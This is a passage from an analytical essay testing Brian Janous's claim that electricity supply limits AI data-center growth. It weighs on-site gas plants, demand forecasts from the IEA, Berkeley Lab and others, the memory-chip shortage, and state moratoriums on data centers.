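On the same podcast, Stephen Lacey, one of the hosts, raised an objection that he attributed to the research scientist Xiao Wang. Turning down a gigawatt of demand in one place may not help a 1 GW data center connect somewhere else. The Brattle model is consistent with this objection, since its 500 MW of small resources replaces 450 MW of generating capacity but only 125 MW of transmission. Janous accepted the objection and said developers should therefore study the transmission system before choosing a site. That is good advice for a single developer, but the best sites get used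 up. Hledik told Utility Dive that spare capacity had become harder to find over two years because data centers had been taking it, although new technology made it easier to create more.

### Building power plants on site

The strongest argument against the claim that the grid limits growth is that a developer facing a wait of five to seven years can build a gas plant next to the data center. xAI, for example, ran its Colossus data center on generators. Such a plant may be less efficient than the grid, but a company racing its competitors may not care. Building one also takes far less coordination than Janous's remedies, which require agreements with utilities and grid operators, each with its own rules. The country has about 3,000 utilities. Janous told Kann in a 2025 interview with Latitude Media that this was where his argument "maybe falls apart".

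In the same interview, Janous argued that on-site power was expensive. A data center with 100 MW of servers might need 120 MW in all, and about 150 MW of generators to allow for breakdowns, but use only 90 MW on average. He estimated that this power would cost $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, while a neighbor on the Texas grid might pay around $20. The $20 leaves out delivery, so the real gap is smaller. At $2,700 per kilowatt, the 150 MW of generators would cost about $405 million, or 16% of the cost of a $2.5 billion data center. Kann pointed out that, by the logic of the watt-bit spread, a company would pay this to start sooner, and Janous agreed that in many cases it probably would.

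His point about gas supply is stronger. A data center that leaves the electric grid for gas power has to join the gas grid, which has its own congestion and may not guarantee delivery. But a developer can look for a site near a pipeline with spare capacity, just as Janous tells developers to look for spare capacity on the electric grid. Gas turbines are also scarce. Long and Lee report that the major manufacturers had backlogs to 2029 or later.

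By Janous's rough count, developers had announced 60 to 80 GW of very large power projects for data centers by early 2026. One in Ohio would provide about 9 GW and cost $33 billion. Janous doubted that many of these projects could raise the money, because no customer had committed to buying the power for 20 years. The lack of committed buyers is a good reason to discount the announcements, but it matters less for a large technology company that builds a plant for its own use.

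Janous also thinks some developers turn to gas because they chose their sites badly. When people told him a utility had quoted them a ten-year wait, he suggested they might be building in the wrong place. He is less critical of on-site plants that supplement the grid. When Kann described a 500 MW data center that could get only 300 MW from its utility and generated the rest itself, Janous said the idea could work, but a battery or a virtual power plant might be quicker.

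They returned to the subject in September 2026, on Latitude Media's *What comes after the data center backlash*. By then, some states were pressing data centers to bring their own generation. Janous said that someone from the turbine maker GE Vernova had told him about a 1 GW data center that was building 2.6 GW of generation, batteries and other capacity. He argued that such overbuilding would worsen the shortage of equipment for everyone else. Kann replied that a developer that didn't need the grid could build in the emptiest parts of the country. Janous doubted that this would remove local opposition, but admitted that he could be wrong.

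On-site plants could free many data centers from the grid, but developers waiting for turbines would still lack the power they need. These plants are therefore a stronger objection to Janous's claim about the grid than to his claim that power will limit AI.

### From expanding the grid to using it better

In the Goldman interview of June 2024, Janous said that expanding the grid was the only way to increase the supply of power within the decade. In mid-2024 he was also recommending grid-enhancing technologies and flexible data centers as an alternative to waiting five to seven years for new lines and plants. In March 2026 he said that capacity was available "if you know where to look". This is compatible with the interview if "expanding the grid" includes getting more capacity out of existing equipment, but the 2024 wording hardly suggests that reading.

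Janous's emphasis had changed by 2026. He said the country would still build power plants but should build "a whole lot less" of them if it used the grid better. This position suits Cloverleaf's business, though the Norris study had also given him better evidence for it. His remark that nobody has power to offer within 12 months can still be true if it takes two or three years to find the spare capacity and arrange to use it. On this account, AI is limited partly by a shortage of equipment and partly by how slowly utilities, regulators and developers reach agreements.

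In September 2026, Janous said he was more open to other solutions than he had been nine months earlier, because much of what the industry had hoped to build would not get built. He now expected the shortage to last until 2030 and possibly into the early 2030s. A longer shortage would partly address Kann's doubt about the advanced grid tariff, since a utility would have more years to charge for early power.

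## How the claim was received and how it compares with later forecasts and events

Within weeks of the Goldman interview, a critic of AI cited it as evidence that the boom would collapse. Executives at Microsoft and Google later described shortages much like the one Janous had predicted. By 2026 memory chips had also become scarce, and several governments had begun to restrict data centers, though mostly for reasons other than the one he had given.

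### A critic and some allies

In *Pop Culture* (July 2024), the technology writer Ed Zitron used the Goldman issue to support his view that generative AI was a bubble. He listed Janous's points about utilities, queues and Northern Virginia as "nightmarish problems" that AI was causing. He argued that AI had no profitable use and also required the country to rebuild its whole power grid.

Janous drew no such conclusion. He did say that the United States had lost the ability to build large infrastructure, but he expected it to manage eventually. His argument also assumes strong demand for AI, since a lack of power can hold back only companies that want to grow. Zitron denied that this demand existed. If he was right, companies would cancel their data centers and most of the power shortage would disappear. Zitron could fairly say that a bigger grid adds to the cost of AI, but on Janous's figures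 the grid is a small part of a data center's cost.

Zitron also got a date wrong. He wrote that the large cloud companies' power demand would grow to "a few gigawatts by 2030", but Janous had said it reached that level by the end of the 2010s. The error makes the growth look about ten years slower than it was, which weakens Zitron's case that AI is straining the grid.

Investors had different doubts. Newsio (2025) reported that shares in power companies fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed cheaper and more efficient. Soon afterwards Caroline Golin, then at Google, told a nuclear-industry conference that "we are in a capacity crisis in this country right now". She said Google had found that the grid could not power its data centers in the short term. This is better evidence than her 2026 recollection of arguments inside Google, because she said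 it while working for Google, a competitor of Janous's former employer.

Other Google executives also treated energy as a problem to plan for. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, told an energy conference that "we are concerned that we are not full throttle on energy", according to ITPro's *Google*. Fortune (2025) reported in December on a three-part plan by Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, to secure enough energy for AI. These companies have a reason to stress the shortage, because they want governments to help them get power faster, but they also have a reason to assure investors that they can keep growing.

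### What the forecasts measure

Most forecasts of data-center demand have risen since Janous spoke. In June 2024, Goldman Sachs' utilities analysts expected demand from American data centers to grow by 15% a year from 2023 to 2030, or about 166% in total. The bank raised its worldwide growth forecast for the same years from 175% to 220% in *How Rising Hyperscaler Reinvestment Impacts the 6 Ps Driving Power Growth/Constraints* (2026). EPRI, the power industry's research institute, expects data centers' share of American electricity to double by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

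The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has changed its forecast less. In 2025 it expected data centers worldwide to use 945 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million megawatt-hours) in 2030. It raised this to 950 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In November 2026 it raised the forecast again, to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026). *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) traces the newest figure to the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

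The most detailed forecast for the United States, in Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), is that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. Two other forecasts cover all American electricity customers. One is by the consultancy ICF (reported in Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*), and the other is by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) (reported in Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*).

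| Publisher | Date | Region | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's utilities analysts | June 2024 | United States | Data-center demand | Up about 166%, 2023 to 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2026 | World | Data-center demand | Up 220%, 2023 to 2030 |
| IEA | 2026 | World | Data-center energy | 950 TWh in 2030, from 485 in 2025 |
| IEA, reported by Euronews | November 2026 | World | Data-center energy | Roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 |
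| Berkeley Lab, by Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | United States | Data-center energy | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843), from 192 in 2024 |
| EPRI, reported by E&E News | 2026 | United States | Data centers' share of electricity | Double by 2030 |
| NERC | 2025 | North America | Summer peak, all customers | Up more than 224 GW in ten years |
| ICF, reported by Howland | June 2026 | United States | Electricity use, all customers | Up 39% by 2035 |
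| EIA, reported by Walton | September 2026 | United States | Electricity use, all customers | Up 2% in 2026 and again in 2027 |

Showing that power is the binding constraint requires an estimate of supply as well as a high forecast of demand. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers they expect companies to buy by the average power each one draws and by the hours in a year, then add the electricity for storage, networks and cooling. They do not model what would happen if the grid could not supply that power, so their 649 TWh is an estimate of what the chips could use. If the grid falls short, companies will leave some chips unplugged and consumption will be lower.

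When forecasters do allow for shortages, tighter supply lowers their forecast. The IEA publishes a high-growth "lift-off" case alongside its central one. *The IEA Weighs in* points out that the only significant change in the agency's 2026 update was to scale back the near-term lift-off case because of physical limits on construction. The agency made this cut while investment was booming, so it is better evidence for a shortage than Goldman's increase. But the limits included the supply of chips as well as power.

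The American and worldwide forecasts are hard to reconcile. The IEA's figures imply that data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024 and that their annual use will grow by 535 TWh by 2030. Smith and colleagues expect use to grow by 457 TWh in the United States alone, which would leave only 78 TWh of growth for the rest of the world, including China. One possible reason is that the two groups disagree about how busy servers are. When Smith and colleagues assumed that servers running AI models were busier and drew more power when idle, their forecast of total American use rose from 649 to 782 TWh. Assuming that companies would install 15% fewer AI chips lowered it only to 578 TWh.

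Past estimates give sceptics some support. Smith and colleagues estimated that American data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, at the low end of the range their laboratory had published that December. The figure was low mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than earlier data showed. The Belfer Center warns that utilities and their customers could be left paying for unneeded equipment if the demand doesn't appear.

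Forecasts of electricity use by all customers also imply much faster growth than the current rate. According to Smith and colleagues, NERC's projections imply that customers other than data centers will use 926 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If data centers add another 457 TWh, total American consumption will grow by about 5% a year. The EIA expects growth of only 2% in each of 2026 and 2027. If growth in 2025 is also about 2%, consumption would have to grow by an average of about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the projected total.

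So far, consumption is growing at close to the 2% a year that Janous assumed for grid capacity in 2024. This doesn't settle whether he was right about the shortage. Growth could be slow because utilities cannot connect the customers who want power, or because many of those customers were never serious. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, delays in connecting data centers also make it harder for NERC to forecast demand.

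### Signs that power ran short

The most direct evidence would be chips that a company owns but cannot power. TechRadar quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying on a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that his problem was power rather than the supply of chips. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more believable.

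Nadella also said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling where Microsoft could install its servers. He described the problem as finishing buildings fast enough close to power, so slow construction may account for some of the delay. Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting, and he was speaking only for Microsoft. Still, this is the situation Janous says he foresaw there in early 2023, almost three years earlier.

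Meanwhile, companies kept opening new data centers. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. Data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projections, and use by AI-focused sites grew by 50%. In May 2026, S&P Global (2026) forecast that data centers' demand on the Texas grid would rise by 35.9% that year to 13.5 GW, an increase of about 3.6 GW. It expected demand in Ohio to rise by more than half, to 5.3 GW. Even if power was limiting growth, these forecasts implied that both states could still add gigawatts of demand in a single year.

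A fairer test compares what companies built with what they had planned. The IEA found that companies had started land clearing or construction for only about a fifth of the gas plants planned at American data-center sites. That suggests long delays or many speculative projects, probably both.

Texas has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. By the IEA's count, large-load requests there rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, when the state's record peak demand was 85 GW. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connections will have no matching generation by 2030. If that share applied to the January total, there would still be enough generation for up to 46 GW of new load, more than half the state's record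 peak. Texas would be short of power only if the projects actually built needed more than that.

AEP's data from Ohio are a better measure of real demand because customers there had to commit money. Janous was right that many requests were not serious. But about 13 GW remained in Ohio alone, nearly as much as the 15 GW he had thought was real across AEP's whole territory. This supports his argument that the grid would struggle to meet the demand.

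Prices in the PJM region also point to a shortage. PJM holds auctions in which power plants earn money for promising to be available when demand peaks. The price for most of the region rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after, the most the rules allowed. Data centers were not the only cause, since old plants had closed and PJM had changed how it counted the reliability of the remaining plants. High auction prices are evidence of too little generation across a region, while Janous's argument is more about delivering power to particular sites. ICF expects the shortage to continue and, according to Howland, found that PJM and Texas have no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027.

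In summer 2026, however, NERC saw no region at high risk of running short of power. Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that analysts considered this temporary relief rather than a solution. A calm summer is consistent with Janous's claim, since Gramlich had expected the shortage to cause longer waits more than blackouts.

### The shortage of memory chips

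Goldman's semiconductor analysts were largely right in 2024 to expect chips to be the near-term limit on AI. By 2026, the IEA was calling high-end memory a binding constraint on AI server production and expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It estimated that memory production could support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide.

Memory prices are stronger evidence against Janous than the shortage alone. According to the IEA, they rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. If power were the only constraint, companies would have little use for more chips and would not have bid up memory prices this much. Many buyers must have expected to have enough power to run the memory they bought.

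Power could still have been the tighter limit. Companies may buy chips early for data centers that will open later, as Nadella's inventory suggests. A power shortage could also increase demand for chips, because a company that cannot get more power has a strong reason to replace its old chips with new ones that do more computing per watt. Neither effect seems likely to explain the whole price rise, so memory and power were probably both limiting growth in 2026, for different companies or at different sites.

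The IEA writes that bottlenecks in energy and in advanced chips have both tightened, but it does not rank them. It adds that data centers now depend on outside investors because they cost too much for companies to pay for alone. By contrast, Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI* (2025) reads the IEA's 2025 report as suggesting that grid capacity, rather than chips, might be the real limit.

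In 2024 Janous said that power would be the main constraint over the medium to longer term, so it matters whether the power shortage outlasts the memory shortage. The IEA says a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. That is less than the wait for a gas turbine or, in many places, a grid connection. If that remains true, memory will become plentiful before power does. But AI demand could also exceed what the new factories can produce, as it did with the existing ones.

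### Why governments restricted data centers

Janous predicted in the Goldman interview that a power crunch would force utilities and states to choose who received electricity. He worried that data centers would be an easy target, because people didn't see them as major job creators the way they would a new Hyundai factory. His examples were Dublin, where the grid operator had delayed new connections until 2028, and Amsterdam, which planned to fine data centers that left idle servers running.

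American governments did begin to restrict data centers. Towns and counties acted first, some with bans and others with temporary pauses, as AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Brookings reports that New York then became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium.

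New York's moratorium stops permits for the largest data centers for one year. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Truth on the Market, August 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had also ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania instead offered faster permits and tax breaks to developers that met a set of standards.

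The Texas freeze comes closest to what Janous predicted because it directly controls access to the grid. Elsewhere, power supply was only one of many concerns. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction nationwide until Congress passed a list of protections. The protections, set out in Debate Arguments, include government review of AI products before release, safeguards for workers and the environment, community approval, and a guarantee that new data centers will not raise utility bills, but no requirement that the grid have enough capacity.

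Electricity bills connect the opposition to data centers with the power shortage. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that one new data center can raise bills across a utility's whole service area. Technology companies have tried to address this concern by pledging at the White House to buy their own power. On Latitude Media's *Open Circuit*, Stephen Lacey described the pledge as political cover for something the companies were already doing.

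Janous discussed the opposition on Latitude Media's *Catalyst* in September 2026. Kann suggested that a data center could lower rates nearby while the industry as a whole raised them everywhere by driving up the prices of gas, turbines and transformers, and Janous agreed. A shortage of equipment can therefore lead to restrictions by raising people's bills, even if no state is rationing power.

But Janous gave several other causes. One was the size of the new projects. Microsoft took almost 20 years to build roughly a gigawatt of data centers in Quincy, Washington, he said, and developers now propose to build as much in 18 months. He thought people overestimated how much water the new sites would use, since many recirculate it. He also blamed dislike of AI itself. People may not want a car factory in their town, he said, but at least they like cars. Citing polls by Politico, he said opinion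 had been steady until September 2025 and then fallen sharply, without any obvious event to explain it.

This account differs from his 2024 prediction that officials would turn data centers away because there was too little electricity. By 2026 he was describing voters who opposed data centers for many reasons, and candidates of both parties who accused each other of supporting them. He was right that restrictions would come, and partly right about the reason, since he had recognized that people saw little local benefit in data centers.

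Janous based his newer forecast of a tight market into the early 2030s partly on communities stopping projects. A shortage of data centers in 2031 could therefore bear out that forecast even if the grid had power to spare.
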